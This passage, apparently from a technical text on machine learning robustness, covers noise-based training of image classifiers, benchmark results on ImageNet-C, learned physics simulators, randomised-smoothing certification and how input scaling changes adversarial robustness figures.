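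People in the same study handled most distortions better than standard pretrained networks did, including some that nobody meets in daily life. Robustness can therefore transfer to unfamiliar distortions in principle, though training on a single distortion did not produce this transfer.

### Larger gains on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, made results easier to compare. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are types of noise, and the other twelve are blurs, weather effects and digital distortions such as JPEG compression.

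In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained the image network Inception v3 with Gaussian noise, drawing the noise level uniformly between zero and a cap. With a cap of 0.4, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%.

A year later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger gain. Training ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1) raised average accuracy across the 15 corruptions from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, the average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the network also improved on damage absent from its training. Training with speckle noise, a multiplicative noise that is not among the 15, gave 46.4% overall.

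Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the training procedure. They started from a network already trained on clean photographs, left half of every batch clean and tuned the noise level. Ford's team trained from scratch and added noise to every image, while Geirhos's team used much stronger distortions.

For a direct comparison, Rusak and colleagues repeated their procedure on Inception v3. This table gives the average accuracy (%) for the noise corruptions and for the other corruptions.

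| Inception v3 | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's team, ordinary training | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Ford's team, noise up to σ = 0.4 | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| Rusak's team, ordinary training | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Rusak's team, noise at σ = 0.4 | 59.9 | 46.9 |

The two studies found similar transfer to the twelve other corruptions, with gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points. They differed mainly on noise itself, where the gains were 3.7 and 19.7 points. The 3.7-point gain is oddly small for a network trained on Gaussian noise. JPEG compression of the test files may have contributed, since Ford and colleagues got lower accuracy on the compressed files than on images corrupted directly in memory. But Rusak's network performed well on compressed files.

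An average over all 15 corruptions also makes noise training look more broadly protective than it is, because three of the corruptions are themselves noise. AugMix, a method that blends several random alterations of each photograph, scored 48.3% overall with ResNet-50, slightly less than training with Gaussian noise. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, AugMix scored 50.4%, compared with 47.1% for training with Gaussian noise.

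### Fog, contrast and frequency

The gains from training with noise vary widely between corruptions. The next table shows some of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, as percentage accuracy. The last column is for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial perturbations that are recomputed as the network changes.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Adversarial training |
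|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 21 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 53 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 56 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 21 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 24 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 51 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 8 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 6 |

Yin and colleagues explained this pattern in terms of frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). An image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming edges and texture. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to test images and measured the error at each frequency. An ordinarily trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones.

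The linear model from the previous section suggests why. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the weight on an input with variance s² by s²/(s² + σ²). Gaussian noise has the same variance at every frequency, but the variance of natural photographs falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. If that variance is 100/f² and σ = 1, the weight keeps 99% of its size at f = 1, half at f = 10 and 4% at f = 50.

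A network that makes little use of fine detail loses little when noise or compression damages that detail, or when blur removes it. But fog adds broad pale patches, which interfere with the low frequencies that such a network depends on most. Lowering the contrast weakens all frequencies, including the low ones. Training the network to ignore low frequencies would be a poor remedy, because they hold most of the variation in a photograph.

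The frequency account correctly predicts the direction of the effect on ImageNet-C, but well-tuned noise lowers accuracy by only two points on fog and not at all on contrast. With Inception v3, Rusak and colleagues found gains of one or two points on both. Adversarial training does far more harm. The account fails on the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, where noise training raised accuracy in fog from 50% to 91%. A digit is a few bright strokes on a dark background, so learning to look for strong strokes may help against both noise and fog.

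Other kinds of training data can help with disturbances that noise training handles poorly. Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with stylised photographs, which have the textures of paintings and so teach a network to rely on shape. Accuracy in fog was 44% with noise alone, 47% with stylised photographs alone and 57% with both. For reduced contrast, the figures were 39%, 43% and 53%. Per-sample normalisation corrects a uniform loss of contrast more directly, because it removes each image's scale.

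### Choosing the noise level

Rusak and colleagues found that the best noise level for ResNet-50 was about σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They added the noise before standardising the images, which meant dividing by standard deviations of about 0.225, so the noise was about 2.2 in standardised units. Noise with σ = 0.5 added after standardisation would be less than a quarter as strong.

Clipping reduces the noise as well. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 takes a mid-grey pixel (value 0.5) beyond black or white about 32% of the time, and clipping brings it back to the limit. Rusak and colleagues report that the noise vector has an average length of 135 after clipping. For a 224 × 224 image with three colours, which has 150,528 values, this is a standard deviation of about 0.35 per value. Clipping also makes strong Gaussian noise resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which may partly explain why accuracy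 on the similar "impulse" corruption rose from 24% to 57%.

A fixed noise level did better than a varying one in their main comparison. Accuracy on the non-noise corruptions was 47.1% with the level fixed at 0.5 and 45.2% when it varied randomly among five values from 0.08 to 0.38. They conclude that varying the level is unnecessary and can hurt transfer. However, all five values were below 0.5, so the varying noise was also weaker on average.

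### Clean data and clean accuracy

When half of each batch was left clean, accuracy on undamaged photographs changed little. It fell from 76.1% to 75.9% for ResNet-50 and rose from 77.2% to 78.1% for Inception v3, though the extra training may explain some of that rise. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more, to 60.5% for ResNet-50.

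Training with noise can help even when only a small share of the images are noisy. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR10 with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur, each at three strengths. They varied the share of damaged training images from 0 to 100% and repeated every setting ten times. Damaging 10% of the training images (4,500 of 45,000) was enough to get most of the benefit.

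When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained only on clean images scored about 25%. With 10 to 20% of the training images damaged in the same way, it scored about 91%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92% whatever the share of noisy training images. Strong blur lowered clean accuracy more when much of the training set was blurred.

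The networks were tested only on clean images and the corruption they had trained on, so these results provide no evidence about transfer to other disturbances. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues list Gaussian noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 without stating whether these apply before or after normalisation, which makes them difficult to compare with the levels on ImageNet-C. They also interpret lower accuracy at σ = 0.5 as a possible sign of too much regularisation. But each network's noisy test set had the same noise level as its training set, so networks trained with the strongest noise also faced the hardest test.

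A linear model would not gain so much from so few noisy examples. If a share p of the examples is noisy, the average penalty is p times as large, and the learned weight for a true weight of 1 is

w = s² / (s² + pσ²)

With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.80 when all the examples are noisy and 0.98 when 10% are. The second model is almost the same as one trained without noise. A deep network can also learn to process noisy and clean images differently, because they are easy to tell apart. That would explain why a few thousand noisy examples gave most of the protection with little loss of clean accuracy. It would also explain poor transfer, since a network that detects one type of damage may process images with another type as if they were clean.

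Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, tried to reduce the clean-accuracy cost in another way. Instead of disturbing the inputs, they added an extra node that outputs a random number and connected it to the network through trainable weights. If z is the vector of a layer's sums, the node changes it to

z + ε · w_N

where ε is the random number and w_N holds the node's weights. Early in training, large noise forces the rest of the network to become less sensitive. Training can later shrink w_N, so the network does not have to keep fitting noisy data to the end.

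On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this method and ordinary noise training at σ = 0.4 were similarly accurate on test images with that level of noise, but ordinary noise training did significantly worse on clean images. That comparison used noise throughout training, so it does not show that the extra node would do better than leaving half the images clean.

The scale problem also arises here, because multiplying ε by 10 and dividing w_N by 10 leaves the loss unchanged but changes the path gradient descent follows. Levi and colleagues therefore had to treat the size of the noise as a separate setting. They got the best results with very large values, close to the point where training broke down.

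### Training against the worst noise

A network may be more vulnerable to noise from other distributions than to Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to find the noise that harmed the classifier most. This second network starts with Gaussian random numbers and transforms each pixel's numbers separately, so it can change the distribution of the noise but cannot create a pattern across the image. A rescaling step gives every noise vector the same length.

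The two networks train in turn, the generator to produce noise that raises the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower that loss. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to it. At intervals, a new generator replaces the old one in case the old one has stopped exposing new weaknesses.

To compare the classifiers, the researchers measured how long a noise vector had to be before it changed the prediction for a typical image.

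| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Worst noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Gaussian and uniform noise of equal length had almost the same effect on every classifier, so the protection from training with Gaussian noise carried over completely to uniform noise. This is probably because the first layers add up many independent disturbances, and such sums are close to normally distributed whatever the original distribution. Protection can therefore transfer between some types of noise, even though it did not transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise in Geirhos's experiments. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels, so its effect also depends on the underlying image.

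Adversarial noise training greatly improved resistance to noise but added little against other corruptions. On the non-noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, it scored 47.7%, compared with 47.1% for plain Gaussian noise. A version whose generator could link neighbouring pixels produced small clumps of noise resembling snowflakes, and it did better on snow, with 39% compared with 36%.

### The shape of the noise

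Injected noise tells a network which changes to ignore, because the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. For a linear model with weights w, noise with covariance matrix C adds the following penalty to half the average squared error:

½ wᵀCw

Training with independent noise on every input adds the ridge penalty from the previous section. If the noise is correlated across inputs, the penalty applies to different combinations of weights.

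Two models each use two successive readings from a sensor. One uses their average, with weights ½ and ½, and the other uses the change between them, with weights −1 and 1. The table gives wᵀCw for three types of noise with σ = 1. In the random walk, each reading keeps the previous reading's noise and adds some more.

| Noise | Average of the readings | Change between the readings |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (independent at each reading) | 0.5 | 2 |
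| Constant offset | 1 | 0 |
| Random walk | 1.25 | 1 |

A network trained with white noise tends to rely on the average of several readings, because independent errors partly cancel. If the noise is instead a constant offset, the network tends to rely on the change between readings, because subtraction removes the offset completely. A random walk disturbs both the average and the change. Training with the wrong noise can therefore make a network rely on the measurements that a real disturbance affects most.

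*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that turns brain signals into text and is trained with three kinds of noise. The recordings came from 256 electrodes in 45 sessions over about 20 months, in a man with severely impaired speech from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. White noise imitates recording noise in each channel, an offset that stays constant within a sentence imitates a shift in an electrode's baseline, and a random walk imitates drift. Some channels are also switched off during training to imitate failed electrodes.

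The white noise had σ = 1.0 and the offsets had σ = 0.2, in the units of the input features, but the white noise matters less than this difference suggests. After adding the noise, the system smooths each channel over time with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is two time steps, which reduces the white noise to about 0.38 and leaves the offsets at 0.2. If later layers average a signal over 100 time steps, the white noise falls to about 0.1, half the size of the offsets.

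The decoder got 23.80% of characters wrong when trained with the full set of alterations and 39.55% when trained without any. The set also included time stretching, cutting and masking, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from noise. Drift was still a problem after training, with error rates of about 10% in early sessions but 40 to 45% in later ones, possibly because the electrodes had moved or their signals had weakened.

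Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured the right shape of noise instead of guessing it. They added the noise to hidden activations of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. For each disturbance, they did the following:

1. Run clean and disturbed versions of the training images through the network and record the difference in a hidden layer's activations.
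2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these differences.
3. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance to the activations.

For comparison, they used unstructured noise, with the same variance for every activation and no correlations between activations. They scaled both kinds of noise to the same total variance. The results below are accuracies (%) under fairly strong disturbances.

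| Disturbance | No noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 62 | 82 |
| Motion blur | 30 | 29 | 64 |
| Rotation | 28 | 30 | 63 |
| Lower contrast | 23 | 16 | 49 |
| Elastic distortion | 79 | 79 | 77 |

Unstructured noise did not protect against blur or rotation, while structured noise roughly doubled accuracy. But structured noise requires examples of the disturbance in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared when the disturbance changed, except between similar disturbances such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or snow and brightness. Noise based on motion blur, for instance, helped little against other disturbances. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

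### Protection against attacks

Noise training gives some protection against adversarial perturbations. Ford and colleagues explain the connection with a linear classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, d is 0.23. A typical noise vector for a CIFAR10 image has length 5.54, so an attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as long.

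The formula also shows why reducing errors in noise gives only limited protection against attacks. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.37. Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to this relation. Noise training and adversarial training both improved both measures, but noise training reduced errors in noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

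Rusak and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where training with Gaussian noise helped against very small attacks, but much less than training on attacks (adversarial training). When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in a standard image file, accuracy was 18.1% after ordinary training, 28.1% after noise training and 58.5% after adversarial training.

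Their results contradict a broader claim by Ford and colleagues, who expected robustness to attacks and corruptions to improve together. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. The formula relates attacks to Gaussian noise, not to corruptions such as fog.

When noise is added to hidden activations, its shape also affects accuracy under attack. With a strong version of a standard attack, Preble and colleagues measured accuracies of 33% with structured noise, 4% with unstructured noise and zero without noise. Unlike the noise for blur or rotation, noise based on one attack also worked against others, and so did noise based on the network's response to Gaussian noise. At a lower attack strength, adversarial training still did better than structured noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57%. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the inputs during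 training and testing also generally worked better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. These accuracies are not guaranteed, unlike the certified protection covered in the next section.

### Larger models and newer benchmarks

A better network can improve robustness as much as training with noise does. Rusak and colleagues found that replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152 raised accuracy on the non-noise corruptions from 42.3% to 47.9% without noise training, while training ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised it to 47.1%.

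More data has had a larger effect. ImageNet-C results often use a relative error score, where lower is better and AlexNet, an early network, scores 100. ResNet-50 scores 77, and the best models that Rusak and colleagues trained score 61. In *Self-training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (2020), Xie and colleagues reached 28.3 with a much larger network and 300 million extra unlabelled images. The "noise" in the title includes dropout and altered images, so the result does not measure the effect of Gaussian input noise.

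ImageNet-C has since become less informative. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that image datasets collected from the web already contain blur, compression and other common damage. A model may therefore score well only because its training data included these corruptions. They built six new distortions that are rare on the web. These were difficult for current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, reversing the 2018 result. For a large pretrained model, adding Gaussian noise is now most useful when the expected disturbance is unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as the noise of an unusual sensor.

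### A simulator's own errors

Some disturbances come from the network itself. A learned simulator predicts the next state of a physical system, such as the positions of particles in a fluid, from the system's recent states. To simulate a longer period, the simulator uses each prediction as input for the next. Its inputs soon contain its own errors, which were absent from the training data.

A simulator can be perfect on its training data and still fail. Suppose the state consists of two numbers that are always equal and never change. One model predicts each number as the average of the two. Another predicts each number as 1.5 times itself minus 0.5 times the other. Both are exactly right on clean data. If an error of 0.001 is added to the first number and −0.001 to the second, the averaging model removes the error in one step. The other model doubles it at every step, so after 20 steps it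 exceeds 1,000.

Training with noise gives a reason to prefer the first model, while training on clean data does not. If the true values have variance 1 and the noise on each number has σ = 0.1, the best linear prediction gives each number a weight of 0.4975, which is almost the same as averaging them. Errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the first model.

Too much noise also makes the state decay. The two weights add up to 0.995 instead of 1, so the state shrinks by 0.5% at each step, and only 37% of it is left after 200 steps. With σ = 0.01, 99% would remain.

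Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used this idea in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020). Their simulator receives the recent velocities of each particle and predicts its acceleration. During training, they added random-walk noise to the velocities and adjusted the positions to match. A random walk imitates how errors build up from one prediction to the next.

When noise is added to a simulator's inputs during training, the target has to change as well. Suppose a particle moves at a constant velocity of 2.0 and the noise raises its latest input velocity to 2.1. The target acceleration then becomes −0.1, to return the velocity to 2.0. If the target stayed at zero, the network would learn to preserve the error. This differs from image classification, where the correct answer stays the same when noise is added.

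Their ablation matches the small example. Long simulations were most accurate at an intermediate noise level, while the error in predicting a single step from clean data rose steadily with the noise. Choosing the noise level with the lowest single-step error would therefore mean training without noise, which gives a worse simulator. With noise, networks trained only on single steps could simulate thousands of steps, with at least ten times as many particles as in training.

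Later work confirmed the benefit for other systems. Pfaff and colleagues used training noise in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (2021), which covers cloth and airflow. Stachenfeld and colleagues reported in *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation* (2021) that learned simulators of turbulent flow were often unstable, and that tuning the noise and the length of the time step fixed this.

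Gaussian noise only roughly imitates a simulator's errors, which tend to have patterns. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter et al., 2022) replaced it with the simulator's own errors. The method runs the simulator for one or more steps, uses its imperfect output as the next training input, and trains it to predict the correct state that follows. The disturbance then automatically has the right shape and size, and changes as the simulator improves. However, the extra steps add computation to training.

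## Can noise guarantee robustness, and in what units?

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness to attacks, which training with noise alone does not, because it also adds noise at test time. The system classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no attack that changes the input by less than a certain length can alter it.

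Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with a proven guarantee, and Li and colleagues later strengthened the proof. Both proofs guaranteed less robustness than the vote actually had. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest radius that can be proven from the vote shares alone.

### From vote shares to a radius

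Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the most common class, and p_B the share for the runner-up. The vote cannot change if the length of the perturbation is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

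The proof considers the worst network that could have produced these votes. When an attacker shifts the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes should stay the same. The network loses votes fastest if the 10% of copies that it assigns to the other class all lie at the edge of the cloud towards which the attacker moves, because copies in that region become more common after the shift. This worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, its share of votes for the original class is

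Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Any other network with the same initial shares keeps at least as many votes.

Ford and colleagues used the same relation to estimate how far a linear classifier is from its nearest error. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing changes no predictions and R equals the exact distance to the boundary. For other networks, R can greatly understate robustness. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote is the same for every input, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one of them. In exchange, the proof needs no assumptions about the network, which can be of any size and design.

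### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true share that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

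The second step uses new copies because choosing a class and measuring its share on the same sample would bias the estimate. The last step assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival class.

More copies give a tighter bound. With σ = 0.5, 90 votes out of 100 certify a radius of only 0.38, while 90,000 out of 100,000 certify 0.63. Even a unanimous vote has a limit:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
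|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months, so they certified 500. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. But even 100 copies require 100 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, which may take too long for a robot or a vehicle.

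Attackers can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius cannot change the winning class, but it can make the vote so close that the system often abstains.

### Training on noise or removing it first

The formula holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network can recognise noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a length of about 194, hundreds of times the certified radius. Training on clean photographs alone gives a network no examples of such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained each network at the noise level they used for voting. Certified accuracy fell when the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

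Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. These are the results (%) for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 without any guarantee scores about 76%:

| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
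| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises the limit but hides more of the image, so accuracy at small radii falls.

The alternative to training on noise is to remove it before classification. In 2020, Salman and colleagues placed a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds, because the proof can treat the denoiser and classifier as one network. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, so they have already learned to handle a range of noise levels.

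The scale of the input matters here too. At each step, a diffusion model takes an image of the form √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ᾱ depends on the step and ε is noise with standard deviation 1. The system must therefore find the step where √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) equals σ and multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ. For σ = 0.5, ᾱ is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.89.

A denoiser makes errors, and a classifier trained only on clean images may not be robust to them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. They searched for the noise that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy (%) on ImageNet.

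| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the sampling error on a score of 74% is about four points. They describe their results as state of the art, but much of the gain since 2019 probably comes from larger networks, since their denoiser alone has 552 million parameters. The comparison on CIFAR10 is fairer because every method used a 110-layer classifier. At a radius of 1.0, their certified accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 22% for Cohen's method. At a radius of 0.25, however, a 2019 method that trains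 on adversarial examples and uses no denoiser scored higher, with 74.9% compared with their 69.6%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that taking five votes instead of one in the denoising stage raises certified accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the noisy copies of one image correctly and 30% of the copies of another, with only one rival class. If the votes are independent, a majority of five raises the first share to 99% but lowers the second to 16%. Average accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, while the certified radius for the first image almost doubles.

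### Converting a radius to raw units

The radius R is in the same units as the noise. If the system standardises its inputs before adding the noise, the guarantee applies to standardised values. An input with standard deviation sᵢ changes by δᵢ/sᵢ in standardised units when its raw value changes by δᵢ, so the protected region in raw units is

Σ (δᵢ/sᵢ)² < R²

In the inputs' original units, the guaranteed region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. For two inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 100, a radius of 0.64 standard deviations allows a change of up to 0.64 in the first or 64 in the second.

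For the patient table, the same radius allows an error of 9.6 years in age or 32,000 per µL in the platelet count, but not both at once. An error of 6 years combined with one of 30,000 per µL has a standardised length of 0.72 and falls outside the region. If the system instead added noise with σ = 0.5 to the raw table and got the same votes, the guarantee would cover an error of about eight months in age or less than one platelet per µL.

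Neither scaling necessarily matches the errors that occur in practice. A hospital usually knows a patient's age exactly, while a platelet count has measurement error, so the system can use a different noise level σᵢ for each input. With a vote share of 0.9, the guarantee covers changes δᵢ that satisfy Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < 1.28². Noise of 0.1 years on age and 20,000 per µL on platelets would then protect against an error of up to about seven weeks in age alone, or 25,600 per µL in platelet count alone. Adding equal noise to standardised inputs implicitly treats errors as proportional to each input's spread.

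Whitening tilts the ellipsoid as well as stretching it. In the patient data, a radius of 0.64 after whitening allows a change of 0.33 when standardised age and platelets move together by equal amounts, and 0.84 when they move in opposite directions by equal amounts. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the direction in which the patients varied least.

For images, multiplying by a single factor usually converts a radius from standardised units to pixel units. If every colour channel has a standard deviation of 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale, a certified radius of 1.5 in standardised units is only 0.34 in pixel units, so it is smaller than a pixel-unit radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by adding noise to the original pixels and making standardisation the first layer of the network. They standardised the images first when comparing their method with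 an earlier one by Wong and colleagues, so those radii have to be multiplied by 0.225 before they are compared with the rest.

Per-sample normalisation has no fixed factor for converting the radius to raw units. If the system adds noise after standardising each image by its own statistics, a radius of 0.64 corresponds to a raw change of about 0.19 in a high-contrast image with standard deviation 0.3, but only about 0.03 in a low-contrast one with standard deviation 0.05. The guarantee also covers constant offsets of any size, as long as no pixels are clipped, because the normalisation cancels them. Adding the noise before normalisation gives a guarantee in raw units.

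To make two radii comparable, a paper has to report the raw input range, any scaling before the noise with its constants, the noise level, and the measure of perturbation size. It also has to report the number of noisy copies and the failure probability, because both limit the radius. The dataset and image resolution must also match.

The size limits in attack experiments require the same conversion. A common limit for CIFAR10 allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, which is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.14 after division by 0.225.

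### The same task with different robustness

Robustness results on different datasets are not necessarily comparable, even in the same units. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered images without changing their meaning and retrained networks on each altered version. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but robust accuracy changed a lot.

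An invertible transformation of the inputs cannot lower the accuracy of the best possible classifier, because the classifier can undo it. But the transformation can still lower robust accuracy, because the attacker's limit applies to the transformed values. Suppose a pixel value of 0.1 indicates one class and 0.2 another, and the attacker can change the value by up to 0.031, which is too little to make the classes overlap. If the camera's settings darken the image by squaring every value, the two values become 0.01 and 0.04. The attacker can now move both to 0.025, where no classifier can tell them apart.

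The effect can be very large in high dimension. Ding and colleagues consider examples spread evenly over a cube, each with d inputs. If the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds one half, an attacker who can change each input by at most ε can cause errors on a share 2ε of the examples. An invertible transformation can make the label depend on the sum of all d inputs instead, which raises the share to at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the share rises from 6% to at least 92%.

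Ding and colleagues blurred MNIST digits to create more grey pixels, and increased the saturation of CIFAR10 images, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. They trained one set of networks normally and another on adversarial examples, and tested each network on the same version of the data it was trained on. An attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10.

| Dataset version | Clean accuracy, normal training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
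|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR10, reduced saturation | 93.8 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR10, original | 95.0 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR10, saturation level 4 | 93.8 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR10, saturation level 16 | 92.9 | 79.4 |

Proven guarantees also vary between versions of the same dataset. A certification method that does not use smoothing showed that a network's error under attack was at most 3.0% on black-and-white MNIST, but could only guarantee an error below 37.7% on the original digits.

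Black-and-white images are easy to defend because a network can learn to round each pixel. If every value is 0 or 1 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.3, rounding removes the attack. Rounding would not work as a preprocessing step for ordinary photographs, because an attacker could change a pixel from 0.51 to 0.49 before the rounding. A robustness figure therefore applies only to attacks made at the same processing stage as the tester's perturbation.

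Ding and colleagues found that neither of two other explanations was sufficient. The first is that saturated pixels leave less room for changes within the 0-to-1 range, but letting attacks leave that range made almost no difference. The second is that saturation increases the distance between classes. To test this, they reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of a blurred version. Robust accuracy was then 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the black-and-white ones, compared with 89.6% for the blurred ones. Reducing contrast only changes the units, since a limit of 0.3 on digits at 93% of their original contrast is equivalent to a limit of 0.32 at full contrast.

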